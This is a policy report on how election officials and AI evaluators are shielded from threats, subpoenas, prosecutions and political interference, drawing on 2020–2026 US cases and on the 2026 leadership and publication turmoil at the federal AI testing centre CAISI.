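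Ruby Freeman and her daughter Shaye Moss counted ballots in Fulton County, Georgia, in 2020. Rudy Giuliani falsely accused them of fraud, and racist and violent threats followed. Their lawyers at Willkie filed a defamation suit in December 2021 (Willkie, 2025). A judge found Giuliani liable by default in August 2023, leaving a jury to decide only the damages, and that December it awarded the women $148.1 million.

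Giuliani filed for bankruptcy within days, which paused collection until a judge threw out the case in July 2024. Court filings showed that as of May 2024 he had just over $1 million in a retirement account, about $94,000 in personal cash and $237,000 in his company's account (Fortune, 2025). The total, about $1.3 million, was less than 1 percent of the award, though he also owned valuable homes.

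Giuliani settled with Freeman and Moss in January 2025. A court filing says he has "fully satisfied" the judgment, but that does not mean he paid $148 million. The terms are secret, so the public doesn't know how much the two women received. KSL's *Giuliani has fully satisfied Georgia election workers' $148M judgment, court filing shows* reports that he said he would keep his Manhattan apartment and Palm Beach condominium. According to Courthouse News, he also said that he and the women had agreed never to defame one another. That promise may be worth more to them than part of the money.

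The suit took just over three years from filing to settlement, and the law firm handled it for free. Few oversight staff could pay for such a case themselves. The case rates as held because the judgment survived the bankruptcy and ended in a settlement. But it is poor evidence that another suit would succeed, especially if the defendant contests liability.

American defamation law also makes it harder for officials to win a suit than for private citizens. An official must usually prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Opinions are generally protected, so an evaluator could not win a case over a claim that her agency is biased or that its tests are worthless. She might win over an invented claim that she took a bribe. A suit is therefore most useful against a prominent person who keeps repeating a specific lie. It does little against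 hundreds of anonymous accounts, many of whose owners could not pay damages.

### Threats against people in AI oversight

AI-related violence has so far mostly affected people who build AI or approve its infrastructure. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay indoors after a reported threat. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of its chief executive, Sam Altman. The same month, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. There appears to be no public record of a comparable attack on an AI regulator or evaluator. Many election officials never reported the threats they received, however, so this absence is mildly reassuring at best.

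The councillor's case is the closest to oversight work, because he seems to have been targeted over an official decision about AI. Evaluators could face similar anger from two sides, whereas election officials mostly faced it from the losing side. Someone who believes a new model could kill people may blame the evaluator who cleared it, and someone who depends on a model may blame the evaluator whose report led to its withdrawal.

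American law protects evaluators very differently depending on their employer:

| Who is the target? | Threats of violence | Publication of a home address |
|---|---|---|
| Federal employee, such as a tester at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Special federal crime, up to ten years in prison | Federal crime if meant to threaten, intimidate or incite violence |
| State AI regulator | General federal law on interstate threats, plus special laws in some states | Depends on the state |
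| Private evaluator or auditor | General federal law on interstate threats, up to five years | General state laws on stalking or publishing private details, where they exist |

A private evaluator helping a federal agency with a test might get some of the protection federal employees have, because the law also mentions people who assist them. If she tested the same model for its developer, only the general laws would protect her. The new election laws would not protect her in either case, and laws for "public officials" usually would not.

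State regulators are better protected than private evaluators, but coverage is patchy. Public Citizen's *Tracker* for public officials in general, which is separate from its list for election officials, shows that several recent laws only let candidates or elected officials use campaign funds for security. Hawaii's two 2026 laws are more useful to appointed staff. One makes harassing a public servant over official duties a misdemeanor. The other sets up a two-year pilot in which public employers can ask a court for restraining orders on behalf of certain employees, so that an employee doesn't have to start a case herself against someone who frightens her.

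In Britain, the gap in legal protection between public and private evaluators is smaller because the main harassment law covers people whatever their job. Staff at both the AI Security Institute and a private testing firm can use it.

A legislature that wants to protect AI oversight should define the protected group by the work its members do. A law could protect anyone who tests or audits an AI model under a legal requirement or an agreement with a public body, including private evaluators, and could cover retaliation after publication. Until such a law exists, a private evaluator's best protection is a contract that commits her employer to paying for address removal, home security and a lawyer if her work brings threats. Large developers can afford these costs, but a small nonprofit may need its funders to pay them.

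### Should evaluators sign their reports?

Evaluators are harder to threaten when their names are not on reports. In 2022, California applied this idea to elections by ending the requirement to post the names of precinct board members, who staff polling places. The name of each county's chief elections official remained public, so voters still knew who was responsible.

Anonymity has drawbacks, however. Readers of an unsigned evaluation cannot tell whether its author used to work for the company she tested or hopes to work there next. A political superior may find it easier to rewrite a report if no named author can object. Evaluators also need public credit to build their careers, and an agency that withholds it may lose them sooner. In a field this small, other specialists can often guess who wrote a report anyway.

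The best compromise is probably to name the head of the body and the person who approved the report, and to let the testers choose whether to be named. The approver should have security in place before publication, since she will attract most of the hostility. For testers who stay anonymous, the body can publish the team's qualifications and any financial ties to the company without linking them to individuals. In a team of three, even those details may identify someone, so an outside reviewer who knows the names should check for conflicts of interest and confirm publicly that the check took place.

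Testers should decide whether to sign a report before they know the result. If they sign favourable reports and leave critical ones anonymous, a missing name will suggest that the finding is dangerous to publish. The employer shouldn't promise complete secrecy, since it may have to disclose the names.

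## Protecting staff from investigations, prosecutions and lawsuits

An employer that keeps its staff's names off a report may still have to surrender them under a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence. In April 2026, Fulton County, Georgia, received a subpoena from a federal grand jury, a panel of citizens that works with prosecutors to investigate crimes. The subpoena demanded the home addresses and personal phone numbers of thousands of people who had worked or volunteered in the 2020 election. Reason's *A Trump-appointed judge quashes a subpoena* (2026) reports that Judge William Ray cancelled it in July. The deadline for charging anyone over that election had passed at least six months earlier, and Ray agreed with the county that the demand was an "arbitrary fishing expedition". For the 11 weeks before his ruling, those people could not know whether the government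 would get their addresses.

### How legal process does harm without a conviction

Legal bills start before anyone knows whether a case has merit. Even a witness needs a lawyer to work out what a subpoena covers and which records privacy law forbids her to release. American courts seldom make the other side pay those bills, even when a judge rejects the subpoena.

Agents with a search warrant can take an office's working materials, as the FBI did when it seized ballots in Fulton County. Judges usually approve warrants in secret and without a hearing, so the office cannot object beforehand. In OPB's *Ballot seizures seemed impossible. Now judges are training on what to do* (2026), the election law scholar Richard Hasen says the Fulton County warrant, once public, turned out to rest on discredited conspiracy theories. The magistrate judges who handle warrants are not election experts, and few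 will know much about AI testing. If agents took an evaluator's laptops, she could lose access to her test questions and results for months.

Legal demands also take up staff time, and they can come from the public as well as from prosecutors. Just Security's *America’s Election Officials Fight Disinformation and Death Threats Ahead of 2024* reports that North Carolina's election office received 330 public records requests in 2022 and 179 in part of 2023, normally a quiet year. Some people really wanted answers, but others sent copied requests, and Maine's secretary of state noticed that some used terms her state doesn't use.

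Finally, the employer may refuse to pay. It might decide that the official acted outside her duties, or have a new head who agrees with her accusers. Staff can worry about these risks long before a subpoena arrives. In the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 45 percent of local election officials were worried about politically motivated investigations.

### A test for telling scrutiny from intimidation

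Oversight staff should face scrutiny too. An evaluator who falsifies a result deserves an investigation, and a body that called every subpoena intimidation would end up protecting her. Four questions help to separate the two:

- **Legal basis.** Does the sender have the authority to ask, and could the answer still lead to a lawful result, such as a charge within the time limit?
- **Timing.** Does the demand arrive just as the official has to make a decision, when it could have come earlier or later?
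- **Breadth.** Does it ask only for what its stated purpose requires?
- **Comparable cases.** Has the sender treated others in the same position the same way, including its own allies?

The list omits motive because outsiders can rarely see it. Some answers should also count more than others. Awkward timing alone proves little, because investigators cannot always choose when evidence turns up. A demand that could not lead to any lawful result, such as the Fulton County subpoena, is much harder to excuse.

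### Federal pressure before the 2026 midterms

In March 2026, President Trump issued an executive order on elections. According to the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, the order directed federal agencies to use every lawful means against state and local election officials and others who did not comply with federal law. These means included withholding federal money from noncompliant states and localities wherever the law allows it.

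On 13 October, the Justice Department told California and Los Angeles County to set aside the ballots of about 20,000 registered voters it believed were probably not citizens. They refused, and the department sued. It then sent local officials letters threatening criminal charges if they did not set aside the ballots of listed voters in their counties (Kuang, Sabalow and Olmos, 2026, *DOJ revives hunt for CA voter fraud after judge stops Trump effort*). Armed Homeland Security officials delivered some of the letters, according to the court order described in *Trump DOJ blocked nationwide from threatening election officials* (Cameron, 2026). Washington state received a similar demand about 405 people.

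At least four California election workers then received federal grand jury subpoenas within about a week. Los Angeles County confirmed that some were directed at its employees (Joffe-Block, 2026, *Justice Department issues subpoenas to California election workers*). One worker received a subpoena at home, according to Raw Story's *DOJ agents subpoena election workers at home amid widening probe* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times report.

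On 28 October, a federal judge in California refused to have the ballots set aside and warned prosecutors to stop threatening officials. The next day, agents delivered another subpoena, to Orange County's election office, for the unredacted records of 60 voters. That day, Acting Deputy Attorney General Trent McCotter also signed letters that appear to have gone to all 50 states. Huseman (2026), in *Days before midterms, DOJ sends another warning of criminal prosecution*, found the letters identical. McCotter reminded officials to keep ballots, registration records and other election materials for 22 months, and warned that wilfully failing to do so could bring a year in prison and a $1,000 fine.

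*The Trump administration's threats to prosecute election officials have stoked fear* (Nissenbaum, 2026) describes a climate of fear in election offices around the country. The most detailed evidence comes from officials' court filings, quoted in ABC News' *California election workers describe toll of DOJ threats in court filings* (2026). Francisco Diaz, who runs elections in San Benito County, did not know whether he might be arrested. He made an emergency plan for running the office without him and thought about how to tell his wife and parents. Santa Clara County rewrote its training to prepare workers for disruption by federal agents, and Contra Costa's registrar was frustrated at "having to spend so much energy" on the threat. Several officials feared that staff and volunteers would quit. The officials wrote these statements to persuade a judge to act, so they had a reason to stress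 the harm, but Diaz's emergency plan and Santa Clara's new training are concrete effects of the threats. It is not yet known whether anyone quit.

### The judge's order did not hold

Civil rights groups and unions, including one that represents election workers, sued on 29 October. The next day Judge Trina Thompson barred the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security from threatening to prosecute officials for lawfully counting ballots that the government disputed. Prosecutors could still investigate real crimes. Thompson found that the threats probably violated the Voting Rights Act and several parts of the Constitution. She set the order to expire on 16 November.

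The order lasted about four days. Late on Monday 2 November, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court voted 2 to 1 to pause it. Within hours, a majority of the court's active judges voted to rehear the case, which put the order back in force as polls opened. Later on Election Day, an 11-judge panel voted 6 to 5 to pause it again (Henderson 2026, *Appeals Court Sides With Trump DOJ on Election Officials Order*).

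The majority thought the order interfered with "core Executive functions", because the executive branch decides whether to open investigations. *Justice Connection Amicus Briefs Sought to Protect Voters and Election Workers* (Justice Connection, 2026) reports that the majority also ruled that the groups could not use the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidation to challenge the letters, and that the ban does not apply to the federal government. Justice Connection filed briefs against the department in the case, so its account is not neutral. Chief Judge Mary Murguia and four colleagues dissented, warning that federal officials could now threaten state officials with prosecution to make them abandon state procedures.

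Other rulings from the same week helped the officials more. The Supreme Court refused to force California to set the ballots aside, and no justice publicly dissented. Judges James Boasberg and Tanya Chutkan each barred the departments from making such demands. On Election Day, prosecutors could again threaten officials, but court orders still barred the departments from demanding the step that the threats were meant to bring about.

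The pressure has continued since the election. Nissenbaum (2026) reports in *Trump and his allies lost on Election Day* that Republicans lost control of Congress, but federal officials have vowed to keep pursuing noncitizen voting and election irregularities in 2027. There appears to be no public record of a charge against an election official for counting the disputed ballots. Justice Connection considers the campaign to have "largely failed". That seems right about the ballots, but it is too early to say the same about the staff, because there are no turnover figures for the period yet.

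### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised its plan to change its corporate structure. It issued the subpoenas through its lawsuit with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was trying to block the plan. One recipient was Encode, a small group campaigning for SB 53, a California law on the safety practices of the largest AI developers. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home in August, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He said OpenAI asked for his private messages with state legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

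Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI company monitor the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. He also said the subpoena had made it hard for the group to buy insurance.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. The question was reasonable for at least one subpoena recipient, the Future of Life Institute, because Musk had given it $10 million in 2015. Encode and the Midas Project denied taking his money. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem "great".

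These groups mostly campaign and publish criticism, so they are not evaluators in the usual sense. But an evaluator who published unfavorable results about a company while it was in a lawsuit could receive the same kind of demand.

### US visa bans on Europeans

On 23 December 2025, the US State Department announced visa restrictions on five Europeans. The best known was Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for digital rules, including the AI Act, until September 2024. The others ran groups that campaign against online hate or disinformation: Imran Ahmed and Clare Melford from Britain, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon from Germany.

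Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of organised efforts to make American platforms suppress American opinions. The dispute was mainly about the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the European Commission had fined Musk's company X €120 million earlier that month. French President Emmanuel Macron called the bans intimidation. Ahmed, who lived in the United States, sued, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

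Nobody on the list was a serving AI regulator, and the State Department did not cite AI rules. Still, the ban on Breton came 15 months after he left office. Staff of the EU's AI Office have obvious reasons to visit the leading American AI companies, and an entry ban would prevent those visits. The Office can reduce this risk by insisting on remote access to models and by always giving each company more than one contact.

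No government investigation or lawsuit aimed at an AI evaluator over a test result appears to have become public since then.

### Applying the test

| Action | Legal basis | Timing | Breadth | Comparable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to the states about records | Sound, since federal law requires officials to keep them | Five days before the election | A reminder of one law | Identical letters, apparently to every state |
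| Demands to set ballots aside | Two judges found them probably unlawful | After voting had begun | About 20,000 people in California | Main targets were California and Washington |
| Grand jury subpoenas in California | An ordinary investigative power | Within two weeks or so of the election | 60 voters in Orange County | Unclear |
| Fulton County subpoena | Deadline for charges had passed | Over five years after the election in question | Thousands of workers and volunteers | Unclear |
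| OpenAI's subpoenas | Ordinary evidence-gathering in a lawsuit | While legislators debated SB 53 | Went well beyond funding, on recipients' accounts | Critics only, though few others were likely to be working with Musk |
| Visa bans | Immigration law gives wide discretion | Weeks after the fine on X | Five named people | Only people who had pressed for stricter platform rules |

The demands over ballots come closest to plain intimidation, because the department threatened people with prosecution for following state procedure. Its list was also inaccurate. Justice Connection cites an outside analysis that found about 40 percent of the names, or roughly 8,000, were not on California's voter roll. The department urged sanctions over that analysis, which is relevant to anyone whose job is to check official or company claims.

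The government argues that noncitizens may not vote in federal elections and that it has a duty to enforce the law. Rahman (2026), in *US takes mass action on election related crimes ahead of midterms*, reports that the department had charged 195 noncitizens across 25 states in nine weeks. The charges are only accusations, but they make it hard to argue that there was nothing to investigate. They do not justify threatening the people who count the votes. Even if all 195 had been on the California list, they would have made up about 1 percent of it.

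McCotter's letters look fairly routine by themselves, since they restated a real duty and every state seems to have received the same text. But other events that week gave officials good reason to read them as a threat. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Late-breaking Trump legal steps as voting expands raise fears*, cites experts who found it unusual for the White House to bring election lawsuits so late. The Orange County subpoena is harder to judge, since a request for 60 records is narrow and prosecutors may have had evidence that nobody else has seen.

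OpenAI's subpoenas were partly legitimate. A request limited to payments from Musk and contacts with him would have passed the test. But OpenAI also sought messages to legislators about a safety bill, which had little to do with who funded Encode. The visa bans penalized a former regulator for lawful work, which also warns the people who now do his job, although the State Department can fairly say that no foreigner has a right to enter the country.

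### Promising to pay legal costs in advance

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone's legal costs and any damages. It is the first protection to arrange because the need for a lawyer comes before every other defence. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a chance *q* that publishing a finding will bring legal action, which would cost *L*, and that her employer will pay a share *s*. Her expected cost is:

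*q*(1 − *s*)*L*

An employee with a 10 percent chance of a $150,000 legal bill faces an expected cost of $15,000 if she has no indemnity. If her employer has promised to pay 90 percent, that falls to $1,500. If the employer will decide only afterwards, and she thinks it equally likely to pay everything or nothing, her expected cost is $7,500. She would still have a one-in-20 chance of owing the full $150,000 and could lose her house, so a vague assurance that "we'll look after you" leaves most of her fear in place.

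A useful indemnity for an oversight employee covers subpoenas and criminal investigations as well as lawsuits, pays legal bills as they arrive, and continues after she leaves. It should exclude bribery and falsifying results, and require her to repay the money if a court finds that she did either. Someone other than her political superior should decide whether the indemnity applies.

The Justice Department decides whether to represent federal employees who are sued over their work, and it generally does not defend them in federal criminal cases. A CAISI tester under investigation by federal prosecutors would have to find her own lawyer.

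Before the midterms, Reuters interviewed more than 50 state and local election officials. More than a dozen said they were hiring outside lawyers to prepare for federal demands for voting records, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US officials prepare for chaos as Donald Trump aims to swing midterms*. Nobody seems to have compared officials with and without paid legal cover, so this report rates advance payment of legal costs as adopted.

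### Volunteer defence networks

The Election Official Legal Defense Network connects election officials with lawyers who work for free. The Center for Election Innovation & Research, a nonprofit, launched it in 2021, and one Republican and one Democratic lawyer lead it. It helps officials of either party, which makes it harder to dismiss as a partisan project. It is also useful when a county's own lawyer answers to the board that wants to remove the official.

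A volunteer may not be free on the day agents arrive, and few can give months to one case. The network, too, is rated as adopted. No public comparison exists between officials who used it and those who did not.

A legal defense network for AI evaluators would face conflicts of interest that are mostly absent in election work. Many large law firms work for AI companies or would like to, and a firm cannot normally act against its own client. The network should check in advance which firms are free to oppose which developers. University legal clinics and small litigation firms may be more useful than well-known firms.

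### Immunity for official acts

Immunity stops certain claims against officials altogether. It also removes a threat that is easy to make, and in Dal Bó and colleagues' model, such threats make officials easier to bribe.

Federal employees in the United States have strong protection against civil suits over their work. In *Barr v. Matteo* (1959), the Supreme Court threw out a libel claim against a federal agency head over a critical press release because issuing it was within his duties. Under a 1988 law, the government usually replaces the employee as the defendant when someone sues over her official work, and people cannot sue the government for libel. A company would therefore have little chance of winning damages from a CAISSI tester for a critical report. The Attorney General normally certifies that the employee was doing her job, but if he refuses, the employee can ask a court to certify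 it.

EU officials have immunity from legal proceedings for what they do, say and write in their official capacity, and they keep it after they leave. This immunity binds the EU's member states, so it could not protect Breton from an American visa ban.

Courts have upheld immunity from civil suits, but it would not have helped California's registrars, because state officials can face federal prosecution for official acts. Private evaluators usually have no immunity. Extending it to them would be risky, since a company wrongly accused by a careless evaluator would lose its only remedy. A narrower law could protect evaluators who run tests at a public body's request, unless they knowingly publish something false.

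### Laws against suits meant to silence

A strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, is a suit brought to exhaust a critic rather than to win. Anti-SLAPP laws let the critic ask for an early dismissal. In California, the critic must first show that the claim concerns speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show that they could plausibly win, usually without first demanding the critic's documents. If the plaintiff can't, they pay the critic's legal fees.

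California's law has protected a research group in a case similar to one that an AI evaluator might face. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that Ahmed runs, over its research on hate speech. X argued that the researchers had broken its terms of service by collecting posts automatically. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. AI companies also have terms of service, so a company that disliked an evaluation could make the same argument. Winning in court protects people only from lawsuits, and Ahmed was later given a visa ban.

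These laws have large gaps. Some American states have no such law. Those that exist generally do not protect against a subpoena in someone else's lawsuit, such as the one OpenAI served on Encode. California's law does not apply when public prosecutors bring an enforcement action. The EU's 2024 directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element.

### Safe harbours for testing models

Evaluators sometimes have to do things that a company's terms of service forbid, such as tricking a model into giving dangerous instructions. A legal safe harbour is a promise that people who do this in good faith will not face legal action. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI, asking developers not to sue or suspend researchers who follow agreed rules on disclosing their findings.

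A company that promises not to sue an evaluator over her testing could keep its word and still cut off her access or subpoena her emails in an unrelated case. A good agreement would therefore rule out retaliatory suspensions and limit any later request for documents to the test in question. It would also say what she must do in return, such as giving the company time to fix a dangerous flaw before she publishes.

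A company's promise does not bind prosecutors. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The department can withdraw that policy at any time, and testing a model for bias or bad medical advice may not count as security research. Only a statute would bind both companies and prosecutors. This report rates safe harbours as adopted where companies offer them, because no public case seems to have established whether a court would enforce one for AI testing.

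### Court orders

A court order comes last because it needs a lawyer, a plaintiff and an existing threat. In the midterm cases, the narrower orders did better. Ray's order cancelled a single subpoena, and the orders from Boasberg and Chutkan that survived Election Day concerned particular demands about lists and ballots. Thompson's order tried to control what two federal departments could say to election officials nationwide, and it lost by one vote. The Ninth Circuit picks most of the judges on its 11-member panels by lot, so a different draw might well have kept her order in place.

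The choice of plaintiff may also matter. On 2 November, the same appeals court refused to pause an order against a Homeland Security programme that sent agents to voters' doors. It accepted that the plaintiffs could rely on the Voting Rights Act because the programme probably threatened their own voting rights. Oversight staff who want an order should therefore consider suing in their own names, or having their employer sue, rather than relying on a sympathetic group to do it. This puts them in the public eye, which some will reasonably refuse.

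Court orders against specific demands have remained in force. Thompson's broad order against threats did not survive a legal challenge, though it may have given officials some protection over the final weekend before the vote.

### Preparing a small evaluation group for a subpoena

A hypothetical American nonprofit has six evaluators and a budget of $1.5 million a year. It has published unfavorable test results for a model whose developer is in a lawsuit with a rival. The developer demands every message the group has sent about the company in three years, which comes to 40,000 emails. If a lawyer reads 50 emails an hour and charges $400 an hour, the review takes 800 hours and costs $320,000, more than a fifth of the year's budget. If the group's lawyer can limit the demand to emails about the test, perhaps 3,000 of them, the cost falls to $24,000.

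The lawyer has little time to object. Under the federal rules for civil cases, a recipient who is not part of the lawsuit generally has 14 days, or less if the documents are due sooner. The group therefore needs the following in place before anything arrives:

1. **A signed indemnity for each evaluator**, with a reserve or a funder's written pledge behind it. The group should buy insurance before its first contested report and check that the policy covers subpoenas, because many cover only claims against the policyholder.
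2. **A lawyer under contract** who has confirmed that she does not act for the developers the group tests. The group also needs the name of a criminal defence lawyer, and of a separate lawyer for any evaluator whose interests differ from the group's.
3. **One person who receives legal papers.** Everyone else, including partners at home, should know to accept the papers, ask for identification, call that person and answer no questions until a lawyer is present. Nobody should ever lie to an agent, which is a crime in itself.
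4. **A written schedule for deleting old messages**, which the group follows all the time. It must stop deleting as soon as it expects a legal demand, since destroying evidence could turn a weak case into a strong one.
5. **An encrypted copy of the tests and results in another place**, so that the work can continue if agents take the laptops. Confidential material from developers should be stored separately, and each contract should say whom the group must notify before handing it over.
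6. **Draft court papers** with blanks for the names and dates. Election officials prepared such templates before the midterms and rehearsed federal intervention, as Votebeat's *Election officials across the country prepare to fight potential Trump administration intervention* (2026) describes. An afternoon's rehearsal would show an evaluation group whether anyone can find the lawyer's number.

When the subpoena comes, the lawyer checks its legal basis and breadth on the first day and offers the developer the 3,000 emails about the test. If the developer insists on all 40,000, she files a written objection within 14 days, and the developer then has to ask a judge to enforce the demand. A grand jury subpoena has no standard 14-day objection, so she would have to negotiate with the prosecutor or ask a judge to quash it before the documents are due.

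## Protecting posts, budgets and publication from political superiors

Political superiors can put pressure on oversight staff, usually without a subpoena, by dismissing the head of the oversight body, withholding its findings, changing whom its staff report to or cutting its budget. Most of these actions are usually legal. In 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, lost two directors, stopped most of its publications and came under closer White House control.

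### What happened at CAISSI

In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the centre, then dropped him within days. The department said it had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still completing the hiring process, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). But MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year because the company would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

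A director who may have to judge his former employer's models raises a reasonable concern, but the usual remedy is to recuse him from those decisions. Burns had also worked for OpenAI. If the Post's account is right, the White House seems to have objected to one company more than to conflicts of interest.

Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and nobody gave a reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). A Commerce official said the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though in April the department had called him the centre's "next Director". Arvind Raman, who had become head of the department's standards institute three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected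 to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November, ABC News reports.

The halt to publication began before Fall left. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models. The order let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISSI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISSI was expected to keep testing models internally.

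Members of both parties objected. In a letter of 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August to ask why both directors had gone, why officials had blocked the reports, and why the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. He requested answers by 1 September, but none appears to have become public.

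The halt was never complete. In July the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which found its hacking ability similar to that of an Anthropic model released in February (CAISI, 2026). Later that month, the centre and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered another Chinese model. Khanna's main complaint was that recent evaluations of Chinese models no longer included results on censorship and propaganda. The administration had told the centre in its own AI Action Plan to research these and publish evaluations "as appropriate".

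Publishing only some results may damage a testing body more than publishing nothing, because readers notice when reports stop, but a report that leaves out one kind of result looks complete. Both July assessments covered Chinese models, so readers could not tell whether CAISSI had found similar problems in American ones.

In October, Reuters relayed a report that the three CAISSI officials due to move to the White House would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. It also said that the Commerce Secretary had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. White House involvement therefore probably began around the time of Burns's dismissal, well before the June order. By November, two former officials were saying CAISSI staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. ABC News puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British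 counterpart receives.

### The case for closer control

According to Gizmodo, officials halted the reports amid concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A report that explains how testers got a model to write a working exploit could help an attacker, which is a good reason to leave out methods but a poor reason to leave out every result. The concern is also hard to reconcile with the July reports, which publicly discussed hacking ability. Khanna quotes the joint assessment as finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In the government's defence, anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so a report on one reveals less than a report on a model that only its developer has.

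A White House official attributed the October move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. This is plausible because some officials believed that CAISSI was already doing work that the June order gave to a new group.

Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Britain's experience offers some support for this. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that Britain's AI Security Institute, like CAISI, lacks regulatory powers but appears to have more influence across government. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Safety documents for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, though the institute's budget is eight times as large, which may explain much of the difference.

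Kratsios has at least supported more money for the centre, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). The article also reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year. In November, its allocation was still a tenth of that.

Influence that depends on one powerful person can disappear when that person leaves. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that Susie Wiles, then White House chief of staff, coordinated AI policy across the government for eight months before staff upheavals left a gap.

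The Environmental Protection Agency is a less encouraging precedent. In 2025 it replaced its independent research office with a unit inside the office of the agency's political head. One official says the administration's priorities now sway the agency's research (Graham, 2026, *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*), though this does not prove that anyone changed a finding. The White House plans a similar move for CAISSI's leaders.

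### Did intimidation drive anyone out of CAISSI?

No public evidence shows that it did. Burns did not choose to leave. Fall's departure belongs in the "unknown" category of the exit record described earlier, because he gave no reason and the department's explanation gives only its own side. Khanna writes at one point in the letter that Fall resigned and at another that the White House "abruptly ousted" him. ABC News mentions other departures without saying how many people left or why.

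The two former officials who spoke about the new reporting arrangement asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. They evidently thought retaliation was possible, but their request is not evidence that it had happened. There is also no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry, and the present arrangement would make that hard to detect.

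### Removal protection and *Trump v. Slaughter*

The usual guard against dismissal is a law limiting the grounds for it, but American courts have made such laws less dependable for agency heads. Members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, serve seven-year terms, and by law the president may remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this rule in 1935.

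In March 2025, Trump dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. Lower courts ordered her reinstatement, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court, with three justices dissenting, let the dismissal take effect while the case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, continued. She was out of her job even though a clear statute, a 90-year-old precedent and the lower court rulings supported her. An American AI regulator built on the same model could not count on removal protection to keep its leaders in office.

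A body that only tests and reports may have a better legal argument for protecting its leaders from dismissal than one that fines companies. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down removal protection for the single director of a consumer finance agency, but it left an exception for expert groups without substantial executive power. Nobody appears to have tried that argument for an AI body. Congress could also put AI testing in the legislative branch. The president cannot dismiss the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, who serves a 15-year term. Such an office could not enforce the law against companies, but evaluators don't need that power to do their work.

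### The new federal job category

The *Slaughter* case is about agency leaders. Civil service law separately protects most career staff by requiring a reason for dismissal and letting them appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. In January 2025, Trump ordered a new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, for career posts that influence policy. The government's personnel office completed the rule for this category in February 2026 and estimated that about 50,000 posts, or 2 percent of the federal workforce, could move into it. Employees in the category cannot appeal a dismissal to the board.

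Supporters argue that managers need to be able to remove people who do poor work or obstruct an elected government. The order also says that employees don't have to support the president politically. But an employee who believes her superior has broken this promise can no longer have an outside body check.

It is unclear whether any CAISSI posts have been moved into the category. An evaluator who only runs tests has a good case for staying out of it, but one who also drafts guidance for ministers or agencies could easily fall into it. An oversight body can reduce the risk by assigning testing and policy advice to different people, though the president makes the final decision. The category could also do damage even if no one is dismissed because, as in Gailmard and Patty's model, insecure jobs discourage officials from building expertise.

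### Cochise, Pinal and Shasta counties

In 2022, Lisa Marra, the election director in Cochise County, Arizona, refused to release ballots for a full hand count that the county supervisors wanted. A judge ruled that the count was illegal. Two supervisors then sued her over the ballots but soon dropped the case. The law protected the ballots, but Marra still worked for the people who had sued her, and she resigned in February 2023. By May 2025, according to Issue One, four people had succeeded her, including an interim director from the county's information technology department.

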